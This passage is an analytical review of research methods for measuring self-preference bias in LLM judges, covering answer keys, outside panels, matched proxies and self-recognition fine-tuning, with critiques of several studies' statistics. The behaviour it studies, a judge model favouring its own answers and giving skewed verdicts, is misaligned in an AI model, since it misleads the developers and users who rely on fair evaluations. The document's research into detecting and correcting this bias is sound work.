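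The 80% line is somewhat arbitrary. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ±8 points, so Gemma-3-12B, which failed with 78%, may be no worse than Gemma-3-27B, which passed with 81%. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, two strong reasoning models, scored 55% and 51%. They too picked their own answers in both orders less than 1% of the time. This may reflect trouble with a prompt that required a single letter rather than an inability to judge, so a failed check is a reason to inspect the prompt before rejecting the model.

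Passing doesn't prove much about close comparisons either, because the main test uses pairs whose scores differ by at most 0.25 points. On tasks with an answer key, researchers can measure competence directly as the judge's accuracy on the disagreement set. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that this accuracy correlated with the model's ability to solve the tasks itself, at 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for factual questions and 0.90 for programming. They recommend testing how well a model performs a task before using it to judge that task.

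## Holding the quality of the answers fixed

To separate bias from merit, researchers need to know how often the judge's own answers are better than the alternatives. They can check this against an answer key or estimate it from other models' verdicts. They can also compare only answers of equal quality, or use human scores to adjust for differences in quality.

### Tasks with an answer key

The most direct method is to use tasks where a program can check the answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues used the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge from MMLU, and the programming tasks in MBPP+. Each of the 11 judges then compared its own answers with those of the same seven rivals.

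Models that solved more of the tasks also picked their own answers more often. The correlation between task accuracy and the raw rate was 0.801 on MATH500, 0.817 on MMLU and 0.771 on MBPP+, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The share of self-picks that were right also rose with ability, so the paper concludes that strong models prefer their own answers mostly because those answers are better. Without an answer key, the same pattern would look like favouritism that grows with ability.

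How often a model picked its own answer also depended heavily on which model it was compared with. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer in 86.4% of comparisons with Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, but in only 15.8% of comparisons with GPT-4o. Ties lower the raw rate and may explain another part of the correlation, as Qwen2.5-3B picked its own answer in 1.7% of comparisons.

Qwen2.5-72B's harmful rate was well above its raw rate on both MMLU (73% against 52%) and MATH500 (86% against 55%). Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models tended to have higher harmful rates, although the trend was weaker on MBPP+. One exception was Llama-3.3-70B, which is about the same size as Qwen2.5-72B. Its harmful rate was also 73% on MMLU but only 34% on MATH500.

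The 86% is less reliable than it looks because it is an unweighted average of seven rates, one for each rival. The rate was 100% against five rivals, 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. Weak rivals are rarely right where Qwen is wrong, so some of the 100% rates probably come from very few questions, yet each counts as much as the rate against GPT-4o.

Two of the published figures also conflict. Against Phi-3.5, the harmful rate of 100% means that Qwen picked its own answer every time it was wrong and Phi was right. But the paper also reports that 100% of Qwen's self-picks against Phi on the disagreement set were right. Both can be true only if there were no questions that Qwen got wrong and Phi got right, and then the harmful rate would be undefined. The results are decent evidence that Qwen often picks its own wrong answers, but the exact rate is uncertain.

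An answer key also measures only one kind of quality. A judge asked to pick the better of two solutions might prefer a clear one with a slip in the last line to a muddled one that ends in the right number. Under the key, that choice is a mistake, though a teacher might agree with it. A key doesn't solve the problem of hard questions that Roytburg and colleagues raise, either.

Chen, Wei and colleagues expect similar patterns on tasks without an answer key, because they think the causes lie in how a model works and how it was trained rather than in the task. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

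### A panel of outside judges

For open-ended tasks, Chen, Wang and colleagues replaced the answer key with the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They took 500 examples each from AlpacaEval (general requests), TruthfulQA (a test of truthfulness) and a set of German texts to translate into English.

Two models answered each question, and each then judged both answers. For each judge, the researchers averaged its probabilities over both orders of the answers and counted the answer with the higher average as the winner. A judge's DBG score is the win rate of its own answers under its verdicts minus their win rate under the panel's verdicts. The researchers capped answer length to limit length bias.

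The clearest pattern was that larger models had scores closer to zero. When Qwen2.5 models of different sizes were compared with Llama-3.1-70B on AlpacaEval, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 percentage points, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1.

Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, did not make the bias worse. In one comparison, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 25.6 points before post-training to 0.2 after it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were not reliably fairer. A version of Qwen trained to reason this way scored 4.8, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, scored 0.6, but it could not have scored above 7.6 because the panel already gave it 92.4% of the wins.

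The result for small models may have little to do with favouritism, because a weak model that guesses also gets a positive DBG score, and the score grows with the rival's lead. When Roytburg and colleagues re-tested the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen, it chose its own inferior answers about half the time, and other models' inferior answers just as often. Scores may therefore fall with size mostly because larger models are more competent judges.

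The panel's verdicts are also only an estimate of quality. To check them, Chen, Wang and colleagues had people compare Llama-3.1-70B's and Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 100 questions. The larger model won 66% of the comparisons according to the panel and 63% according to the people. But the panel and the people agreed on only 74 of the 100 questions, and about 54 agreements would be expected by chance at those win rates.

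A three-point gap between the panel and the people is as large as many of the DBG scores for bigger models, and a sample of 100 is too small to show whether the true gap is zero or ten. The method can detect a 20-point bias, but a score of 2 could easily come from error in the panel.

In the paper's test of proprietary models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two other models reversed their verdicts on more than 45% of the questions, and the researchers could not see the models' probabilities. With the reversals set aside, Haiku picked its own answer in 96.6% of the remaining cases, while the panel preferred Haiku's answer in 88.0%. But the panel's figure appears to cover all the questions, including those excluded from Haiku's figure. This mismatch could account for part of the 8.6-point difference, and the paper concludes only that Haiku may favour its own answers.

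### Pairs of equally good answers

Yang and colleagues tried to compare equally good answers instead of estimating which one deserved to win. Twenty models each answered 100 questions from AlpacaEval. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated all 2,000 answers for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity on a ten-point scale in steps of 0.25, and the researchers averaged their scores. Two answers to the same question counted as equally good if their scores differed by at most 0.25 points.

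Each judge saw its own answer next to every equally good answer by another model, in both orders. Let ρ be the share of these pairs in which it picked its own answer both times. The judge also compared pairs of answers by other models, in which both answers were close in score to its own and to each other. The researchers chose one answer in each of these pairs as the target. Let ρ₀ be the share in which the judge picked the target both times. Its self-preference is the difference:

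β = ρ − ρ₀

Position bias lowers both shares, so the subtraction corrects for it. These are the results for six of the 20 judges:

| Judge | Own answer picked in both orders (ρ) | Target picked in both orders (ρ₀) | Self-preference (β) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 0.476 | 0.352 | +0.124 |
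| Grok-4-Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | +0.035 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had a self-preference close to zero. Of the 13 that passed the competence check, six had a self-preference above +0.08, four below −0.08, and three in between. The quality of a model's answers had no clear relationship with its self-preference.

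The paper's breakdown by type of task is less reliable. Two of its tables give different values for Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking on the same tasks. The three main types cover 86 of the 100 questions, yet in both tables their values are all far above the overall figure of +0.124.

The method depends on the matched answers being equally good. Yang and colleagues tested this by having three experts sort 1,000 answers, ten per question, into groups of equal quality. The researchers chose answers with close scores to make the test hard. For 79.8% of the pairs, the experts' groups and the models' scores agreed on whether the two answers were equally good. This is fairly reassuring for such difficult cases, but the two still disagreed on about one pair in five.

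The two scorers also disagreed by more than 0.25 points on over half of the answers, and by 0.54 points on average, so a limit of 0.25 is too fine for these scores. The researchers repeated the analysis with limits between 0 and 0.75 and reached the same main conclusions, but changing the limit doesn't make the scores more accurate.

Noisy scores can also match two answers when the stronger model's is actually better. Suppose one model's answers usually deserve a 9 and another's usually deserve a 7, and both get an 8 on some question. The first score is more likely to be too low and the second too high, so the stronger model's answer is probably still better. A strong judge could therefore pick its own answers slightly more often in "equal" pairs because they are better.

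The paper argues that subtracting ρ₀ also removes general preferences, such as one for long answers. I don't think the formula can do this.

The baseline ρ₀ counts each pair of outside answers twice, with each answer as the target once, so a preference for long answers helps the target as often as it hurts it. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer and also writes longer answers than every rival. Its ρ is 1 and its ρ₀ is 0.5, so its self-preference β is +0.5, even though it would pick an equally long answer by another model just as often. A high β therefore shows that a judge prefers answers like its own, but not that it prefers them because they are its own.

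### Regression on human scores

For judges that give marks, Spiliopoulou and colleagues adjust for quality with a regression. In slightly simplified notation, the equation is:

mark = a + β × (human score) + γ × (own answer) + λ × (answer by a relative) + error

The term a covers leniency and the aspect of quality being marked. Here β (unrelated to the β of the previous method) measures how closely the marks follow the human scores, and γ is the bonus the judge gives its own work. "Own answer" and "answer by a relative" are 1 when they apply and 0 otherwise. A relative is another model in the same family, such as an earlier version of the judge.

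Suppose two answers both have a human score of 0.5, the constant a is 0, the weight β on the human score is 0.8, and the bonus γ for the judge's own answers is 0.25. The judge is expected to give a rival's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own answer 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. If its own answers are usually worse than its rivals', its average marks may look fair because the bonus offsets the difference in quality. If they are usually better, the gap in marks will be larger than the bonus. Including the human score separates the bonus from the difference in quality.

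Nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, each answered 596 prompts, for a total of 5,364 answers. Three trained people rated each answer on six aspects, such as helpfulness, completeness and correctness, and the nine models then rated the same answers. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers higher than the human scores justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, especially for faithfulness to the source text.

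The bonuses were small, but so were the differences between the models. Average marks were mostly between 0.90 and 1.00, and a bonus of about 0.02 is comparable to the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so it could put the two in the wrong order on a leaderboard. The researchers used a 10% significance level, so about one of nine unbiased judges would show a significant bonus by chance. A single borderline result is therefore weak evidence, though the main results also held when the researchers controlled for length, changed the form of the equation or removed the weakest models.

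Noise in the human scores is a bigger concern. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but they would often have agreed by chance because most answers got high marks. Their agreement averaged only 0.28 on a measure that corrects for this, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the human scores miss real differences in quality that a judge detects, the regression can count a deserved high mark as self-preference.

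The method also assumes that people and judges have the same preferences about things like style. A judge that rates a plain style higher than people do, and writes that way, will seem to favour itself. Roytburg and colleagues add that a single bonus does not separate harmful from legitimate self-preference.

### Preference for models of the same family

The other coefficient, λ, measures whether a judge also favours other models in its family. GPT and Claude judges did, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, gave extra marks to both Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Models in the same family may share training data and design, so they may judge answers by similar standards.

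Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked whether this apparent favouritism came from the human raters' tastes. They removed one family of models from the data, used its average scores in place of the human scores, and repeated the analysis for the other families. GPT and Claude judges still favoured models from their own families. However, the study covered few models. Only two were GPT models, so the GPT result depends on how GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored each other.

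Family preference can hide self-preference when a judge compares its own answers with those of a related model. If a judge inflates the scores of its own answers by 0.02 and those of an earlier version of itself by the same amount, a comparison between the two will show no bias. A test of self-preference should therefore include models from other developers and report the results for related models separately.

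### Preferences of the outside judges

Family preference also matters for the models used to judge the true quality of answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues chose a panel of models they were not testing, and Yang and colleagues said they excluded the scorers' families from the test. But both studies used a Gemini model to assess quality and tested Gemma models, which also come from Google.

In the panel study, if Gemini favored Gemma's answers, Gemma would seem to deserve to win more often, which would lower its DBG score. The majority rule limits this effect because Gemini's vote changes the outcome only when the other two members disagree. Suppose they disagree on 20% of questions, and Gemini votes for Gemma on 70% of those when it should do so on 50%. Gemma's deserved win rate would then be 4 percentage points too high, which is enough to hide a small bias.

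With only two scorers, a biased one can't be outvoted. If Gemini adds half a point to Gemma's answers, their average score rises by 0.25, the largest gap allowed between two answers counted as equal. Gemma's answers would then be paired with slightly better ones, and Gemma would seem to favour itself less than it does. Such a bias in Gemini's scores therefore can't explain the self-preferences of +0.181 and +0.152 found for the two Gemma models in the study, and if it occurred, the true values were higher.

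Choosing unrelated models for the panel doesn't remove biases that most models share. The derivation behind the DBG score assumes that the panel members' biases are small or cancel out. If all three score detailed answers with many headings too highly, combining their votes makes the verdict more stable but leaves that bias in place. The panel will then credit a judge that writes in that style with more wins than it deserves, and the judge's self-preference will look smaller than it is.

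The same problem makes negative results hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5's self-preference of −0.229 may mean that it underrates its own answers, or that GPT-5 and Gemini overrate Sonnet's answers and Sonnet is right to prefer the others. Human verdicts on a sample of those pairs would help decide which. An easier check is to see whether the results change when the panel includes models from other developers, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues did with their replacement scores.

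### Whether stronger models favour themselves more

The studies seem to disagree about how self-preference varies with model strength or size. Chen, Wei and colleagues found higher harmful rates in stronger models, Chen, Wang and colleagues found lower DBG scores in larger ones, and Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship. Much of the disagreement is probably due to the studies measuring different quantities.

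A strong model can have a high harmful rate even when its overall bias is small, and a small model can get a high DBG score by guessing. The equal-pair study is less prone to both problems and also tested the newest models, so its finding is probably the best guide to current judges. It found that a model's strength is a poor predictor of whether it will favour itself.

### Which method suits which task

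| Task | Suitable method | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, factual questions and code | Answer key | The number of questions on which the judge is wrong and the rival is right |
| Open-ended answers, compared in pairs | Panel of outside judges | Agreement with people on a sample, and family links to the tested models |
| Many judges on open-ended tasks, with little money for human ratings | Pairs with equal scores | The judges' competence, the noise in the scores, and differences in style |
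| Marks on a scale, with human scores for the same answers | Regression | Agreement between the human raters, and rivals from several families |

An answer key is the best choice wherever one exists, because scores based on it don't depend on an answer's style or on which model family wrote it. For other tasks, the choice depends largely on cost. Yang and colleagues paid about $78 for model scores on their 2,000 answers and estimated that human ratings would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

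A sensible compromise is to have people rate a random sample of the answers and use a panel for the rest. If the panel's win rates differ from the human ones by three points on that sample, a measured bias of two points is too small to act on. An essay benchmark with close scores at the top may therefore need more human ratings, or a judge from a developer with no model in the competition.

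## Separating self-preference from difficulty with hard questions

An answer key can show that a judge picked its own wrong answer, but not why. The harmful rate, H, comes only from questions the judge itself got wrong, and the judge may not be able to tell which of two solutions to these questions is right. It may then guess, or go by something superficial such as length or a confident tone, and sometimes pick its own answer by accident.

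To tell whether the H of 60% in the running example reflects favouritism, we need to know how often the same judge picks other models' wrong answers on the same questions.

### The matched-proxy control

Roytburg and colleagues measure this with matched proxies. For one judge and one rival, the procedure is as follows:

1. Use ground truth to find the questions on which the judge's answer lost to the rival's.
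2. For each question, find other models whose answers also lost to that same rival answer. These answers are the proxies.
3. Show the judge its own answer next to the rival's, in both orders, and average the probability it gives to its own.
4. Show the judge the proxy's answer next to the same rival answer, again in both orders, and average the probability it gives to the proxy. If there are several proxies, average over them too.
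5. Subtract the second probability from the first.

For question i, the difference is:

Δᵢ = P(judge picks its own answer over the rival's) − P(judge picks the proxy over the rival's)

The second comparison keeps the same question and rival answer but replaces the judge's own answer with a proxy the judge didn't write. If the judge is only guessing, it should pick the proxy about as often as its own answer, and the differences should average out to zero. A positive average measures how much more often the judge picks its own answer than the proxy.

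In the running example, the judge picked its own wrong answer in 18 of 30 cases. Suppose it picks the matched proxy in 15 of the same 30. Its harmful rate is 60%, the proxy rate is 50%, and the excess is 10 percentage points. We would therefore expect 15 of its 18 wrong picks even if another model had written the answer.

The last step is a paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error:

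t = average of Δ / (standard deviation of Δ / √N)

Here N is the number of questions. The test is paired because each question serves as its own control. Suppose the judge picks both wrong answers on 13 of the 30 questions, only its own wrong answer on 5, only the proxy on 2 and neither on 10. The average difference is (5 − 2)/30 = 0.10 and the standard error is about 0.088, so t is about 1.1. A judge with no self-preference would show a gap at least this large about 13% of the time, so 30 questions are too few to establish a 10-point excess. It would take about 65 with the same proportions.

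### What remained after the control

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier experimental designs, including the tasks with answer keys from Chen, Wei and colleagues and the news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues. They tested 16 models on nine datasets. Most of the judges, such as Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, date from 2024 or earlier.

These rows from their main table show how widely the results vary. The proxy rate is the harmful rate minus the published excess.

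| Judge | Task | Wrong answers | Harmful rate | Proxy rate | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU (factual questions) | 58 | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 (mathematics) | 20 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 50 | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 283 | 28.9% | 16.6% | +12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Translation | 690 | 42.4% | 39.3% | +3.1 |
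| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 129 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4 | XSum (news summaries) | 104 | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

All five positive values in this table are statistically significant. In the full table, 28 of the 54 results are significantly above the control and 21 are at or below zero. If no judge favoured itself, about three of the 54 tests would be significant by chance, so some self-preference clearly remains. But it is much smaller than the harmful rates. On MATH500, the 11 judges had an average harmful rate of 39% and an average excess of 2 points. On MMLU, the averages were 49% and 7 points.

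The paper's headline figure is that evaluator uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference, leaving about 10% above the control. The 89.6% matches the average relative drop across the 50 results that don't involve news summaries. A result that falls below zero counts as a drop of more than 100%, so Llama-3.2-3B's change on MMLU from 18.7% to −12.6% counts as 167%. The figure also treats the whole harmful rate as measured bias, so a judge that picks at random would show a 100% drop even though it isn't biased.

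The lay summary by Roytburg and colleagues describes the 89.6% as the share of reported instances that show no sign of true self-preference. The table doesn't support this, since just under half of the results fail the test. The paper also reports 37,448 comparisons in total, but the case counts in the main table add up to 23,399, so it is safer to rely on the individual rows than on either total.

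The control also changes which judges look worst. On the programming tasks in MBPP+, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest harmful rates, at 25.8%, but the highest excess, at 10.3 points. Someone choosing a judge by its harmful rate would have preferred Qwen to Llama-3.1-8B, which had a rate of 29.6% but an excess of only 1 point.

Weak rivals explain some of the most extreme harmful rates. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its own wrong mathematics answers with right ones from Mistral-7B, it gave its own an average probability of 99.6%. It gave other models' wrong answers about 95%, so the excess for its own was only 4.9 points. Qwen apparently rejected Mistral's right answers almost regardless of which wrong answers they were compared with.

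### Uncertainty in the verdicts

Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether judges are more confident when their own answer is in the comparison. They measured uncertainty with Shannon entropy. If a judge gives one answer the probability p, the entropy of its verdict is:

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 when the judge is split evenly and falls to 0 when the judge is certain. At p = 0.9, it is about 0.47.

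On questions the judges had got wrong, judges that were more uncertain in comparisons with their own answers also tended to be more uncertain in comparisons with proxies, which were other models' wrong answers (the entropies correlated at 0.85). In 41 of 56 experiments, verdicts were also more uncertain on questions the judge had got wrong than on those it had got right. Both findings fit the idea that harmful picks come from difficulty with the question.

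The entropy results are weak evidence against self-preference, though, because entropy doesn't show which answer the judge favours. A judge that gives its own wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and the proxy 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 in both cases, even though it strongly favours itself. The difference between the two probabilities is much more informative. The entropy gap also correlated only weakly with the harmful rate, at 0.25.

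### Proxies with a different mistake

The control works only if the judge rates its own wrong answer and the proxy's wrong answer as equally plausible, which it may not. Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is C, the judge answered B and the proxy answered D. If the judge rates B as much more likely than C to be correct, it will pick B over C, but that doesn't make it more likely to pick D over C. The excess is then positive because the judge repeats the mistake it made when answering the question, and it would do so whoever had written B.

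Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by repeating the analysis using only proxies that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. On multiple-choice questions, this keeps the chosen letter fixed and changes only the reasoning. In a separate check, they used only the two proxy models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The table gives the excess in percentage points, averaged across MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+, for five of the 11 judges, with standard errors in parentheses.

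| Judge | All proxies | Same wrong answer | Two closest in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +12.8 (1.7) | +7.9 (2.5) | +7.9 (3.8) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +11.6 (1.7) | +11.8 (2.4) | +3.9 (3.9) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.4 (1.8) | +13.5 (2.3) | +2.1 (3.2) |
| Gemma-2-27B | −6.8 (1.8) | −4.1 (2.7) | +3.2 (3.8) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.6 (1.5) | −1.9 (2.1) | −3.8 (1.5) |

The middle column is probably the paper's best evidence that some self-preference is real. Three strong judges preferred their own wrong answers to other models' versions of the same wrong answers, so agreement with the final answer can't explain the preference. They may have favored their own reasoning or wording.

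Roytburg and colleagues describe the three sets of results as consistent, with only two judges changing sign, but four of the 11 judges change sign in their table. The "all proxies" column should also agree with the main results, but it doesn't. Gemma-2-27B averages −6.8 in that column and +3.6 over the same three tasks in the main table. The check is useful for the few judges with a large excess, but it can't show whether an excess of a few points is real.

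### Proxies that are better or worse than the judge

A proxy answer that lost to the rival's may still be much better or worse than the judge's own. This matters most for the strongest and weakest judges in the group. The models that fail the same questions as a very strong judge are mostly weaker than it, and their mistakes may be easier to spot. The judge would then pick its own wrong answer more often than theirs, and the excess would be too high. For a weak judge, the same problem would make the excess too low.

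This could make stronger models seem to favour themselves more. The main MMLU results show that pattern in the Qwen2.5 family, where the excess rises steadily with model size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion.

Roytburg and colleagues respond that the selection of proxies balances itself, because a very strong model rarely fails and so rarely serves as a proxy for a weak judge. They found a correlation of 0.85 between the judges' win rates and the average win rates of their proxies. The match is good overall, but the check with the two closest proxies suggests it is not close enough for the strongest judges. In that check, the excess fell by more than a third for Qwen2.5-72B, by about half for Llama-3.3-70B and by two-thirds for Qwen2.5-32B.

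Differences in quality may also explain the strange results on news summaries. GPT-4 gave other models' losing summaries a probability of 70%, compared with 47% for its own. Its proxies, Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, were all released after GPT-4, so their summaries may have been better than GPT-4's even where they lost to the same rival.

The labels are another weak point because summaries have no answer key. GPT-5.2 chose the better summary, using a prompt the researchers had first checked against a small number of human judgements. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4 are both OpenAI models. If GPT-5.2 rates GPT-4's summaries too highly, the ones it marks as losing will be clearly bad, while some of the proxies it marks as losing will be good. GPT-4 would then be right to pick the proxies more often, and the excess would be negative. The −22.8 is therefore poor evidence either that GPT-4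 undervalued its own summaries or that it judged them fairly.

For translation, truthfulness and general requests, the labels came from the same three-model panel that the original study used. Chance-corrected agreement between pairs of panel members was 0.60 to 0.68. Random errors in the labels affect the judge's answers and the proxies alike, so the subtraction removes some of them, but it does not remove a preference that the panel shares with only some of the models. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend human labels for future work.

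### Proxies that resemble the judge's own text

A proxy can also be too similar to the judge. Suppose a judge gives its own wrong answers a 60% probability of being correct, those of related models 55% and those of unrelated models 40%. Against unrelated proxies, its excess is 20 points. If half of the proxies are related models, the proxy average rises to 47.5% and the excess falls to 12.5 points, although the judge hasn't changed.

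Roytburg and colleagues allowed models from the judge's own family as proxies. When they removed these models, the average difference rose only slightly, from about 0.020 to 0.023, but the effect could be larger for a particular judge.

Removing models from the judge's family also doesn't remove every model similar to the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of family preference in judges that never score their own outputs, cites earlier evidence that judges favour models that behave like them even without a family link. If this is common, any control built from other models' answers will hide part of the judge's preference for familiar text. The excess is best understood as the judge's preference for its own answers over those of the particular proxy models.

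### Too few mistakes to measure

Qwen2.5-72B's excess of 20 points on MATH500 is imprecise because it is based on only 20 cases. The published significance level implies a margin of error of about ±10 points, so the true value could plausibly be from 10 to 30. The excess also varies widely with the rival model, from 4.9 points against Mistral-7B to 38.8 against GPT-3.5 Turbo, and some of these figures must come from only a handful of questions.

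Small samples also make the count of significant results hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B had an excess of 9.4 points on MATH500 but narrowly missed significance with 29 cases. Llama-3.1-8B had an excess of just 1 point on MBPP+ but reached significance because it had 107 cases. Qwen2.5-7B is the greater concern for a benchmark maker. The simplest fix is to give strong judges harder tests so that they make more mistakes, which enlarges the sample.

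### Evidence from newer judges

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, independently tested newer models and found more self-preference than Roytburg and colleagues did. They had 12 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, check one requirement at a time. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each requirement was a unit test, and the judge decided whether the code passed it, with the correct answer known from running the code.

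One measure of self-preference divides how often a judge wrongly passes its own failing code by how often it wrongly passes failing code from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 20.2 for GPT-5, 6.0 for the open model GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a judge can have a high ratio even if it makes few errors overall. GPT-5 was right about 97% of the tests. A judge that wrongly passed 20% of its own failing code and 1% of other models' would also have a ratio of 20.

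GPT-5's mistakes could also be harder to spot than other models'. Pombal and colleagues therefore sorted the outputs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them, and recalculated the ratio within each level of difficulty. Among the hardest outputs, GPT-5's ratio was still 13.7 and Claude's was 1.9, but GPT-oss-120B's fell to 1.1, which is not clearly different from 1. Difficulty seems to explain much of the result for GPT-oss-120B, but only some of it for GPT-5.

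Pombal and colleagues compared each judge only with models of similar quality on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. GPT-5's self-preference ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.38, but Qwen3-235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95, and several other judges were also at or below 1. Their conclusion that self-preference shrinks in places under these controls "but never disappears" is therefore true of GPT-5 but too strong as a general statement.

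GPT-5's result on code may come from repeated mistakes. A model that misreads a problem when it writes a program may misread it the same way when it checks the program, and so miss its own bug. Sorting by difficulty doesn't remove this effect, but comparing against proxies with the same bug would, if researchers could find enough of them.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* supports Roytburg and colleagues more directly. Ten recent models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and all ten then rated every selection on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made it. The models wrote no story, so a judge couldn't favour its own wording. Seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average than the others'. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after adjusting for selection quality and each judge's strictness, and leaving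 out two judges that gave almost everything the same marks. Individual judges still varied considerably in both directions, so the average doesn't rule out self-preference in a particular judge. The design also can't detect a preference for familiar wording.

In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, however, the eight judges also showed self-preference in simulated consultations with patients, where it averaged 0.5 to 0.6 positions. The study has no matched proxies, but guessing can't explain all of its results. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average. The other judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers near the top, so random ranking would have made it look biased against itself, but it showed self-preference.

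Shared beliefs could still explain the medical result. A model that considers one drug the best first treatment will recommend it in its answer and reward answers that recommend it. Researchers could test this by comparing the judge's ranking of its own answer with its ranking of another model's answer that gives the same recommendation.

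## Testing whether the model favours text because it recognizes it

A judge may prefer its own answers because it recognizes them, but a correlation between recognition and preference is not enough to establish this. The style of an answer could lead the judge both to prefer the answer and to identify it as its own. Or the judge might conclude that an answer is its own because it considers the answer good.

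A convincing test would change only how well a judge recognizes its own text and measure whether its preference for that text changes too. Panickssery and colleagues attempted this in 2024 by fine-tuning two of their three judges.

### Recognition before training

Panickssery and colleagues showed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 the pairs of news summaries from the preference test and asked each model which summary it had written. They report an accuracy of 73.5% for GPT-4, although its scores on the two datasets, 0.67 on XSum and 0.75 on CNN/DailyMail, average 0.71. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored between 0.48 and 0.54, where chance is 0.50. All three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones.

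The models were worse at recognizing their own summaries when they saw one summary at a time and answered yes or no. GPT-4's average confidence that it had written a summary was below 20% for every source, including itself. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, it was above 70% for every source.

GPT-4 also preferred its own summaries much more often than it recognized them. On CNN/DailyMail, it preferred its own summary in both presentation orders in 88% of pairs, but correctly identified it in both orders in only 60%. So in at least 28% of pairs, it preferred its own summary in both orders but failed to identify it in at least one.

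### Training models to recognize themselves

To change how well models recognize their own text, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries from up to 500 articles, with the model's own summary as the correct answer. They then tested recognition and preference on 500 other articles. As a control, they trained more copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. They trained other copies to always answer "1" or to answer at random.

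These are some of the results for GPT-3.5:

| Training | Recognition, XSum | Preference, XSum | Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | Preference, CNN/DailyMail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Recognition, 10 XSum examples | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Recognition, 500 XSum examples | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Recognition, 500 CNN/DailyMail examples | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
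| Length, on CNN/DailyMail | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Vowel count, on CNN/DailyMail | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Readability, on CNN/DailyMail | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

When Panickssery and colleagues plotted recognition against preference for all the trained models, the points fell roughly along a straight line, with preference rising almost as much as recognition. The effect of training on one dataset carried over to the other. Better summaries can't explain a preference of 0.90, since the human raters had ranked GPT-3.5's summaries below GPT-4's.

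The paper reports that both models passed 90% accuracy after 500 examples. The detailed results support this for GPT-3.5 but not for Llama 2, whose recognition scores after this training range from 0.45 to 0.79. Some of the Llama 2 figures are also impossible. The copy trained on CNN/DailyMail to answer "1" every time has a published recognition score of 0.95 on that dataset, yet in about 98% of pairs it chose a different text when the order was swapped. A judge that does this so often can't score much above 0.75 when its confidence is averaged over both orders. The evidence for a linear relationship between recognition and self-preference therefore comes mainly from GPT-3.5.

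### Problems with the causal inference

Fine-tuning also made GPT-3.5 more confident in general. Because the scores are averages of confidence, a judge that gives its own summary 55% before training and 90% afterwards will show a much stronger preference even if its verdicts stay the same. Confidence explains only part of the increase, because the verdicts changed too. After training on XSum, GPT-3.5 preferred its own summary in both orders for 85% of XSum pairs, up from 30%.

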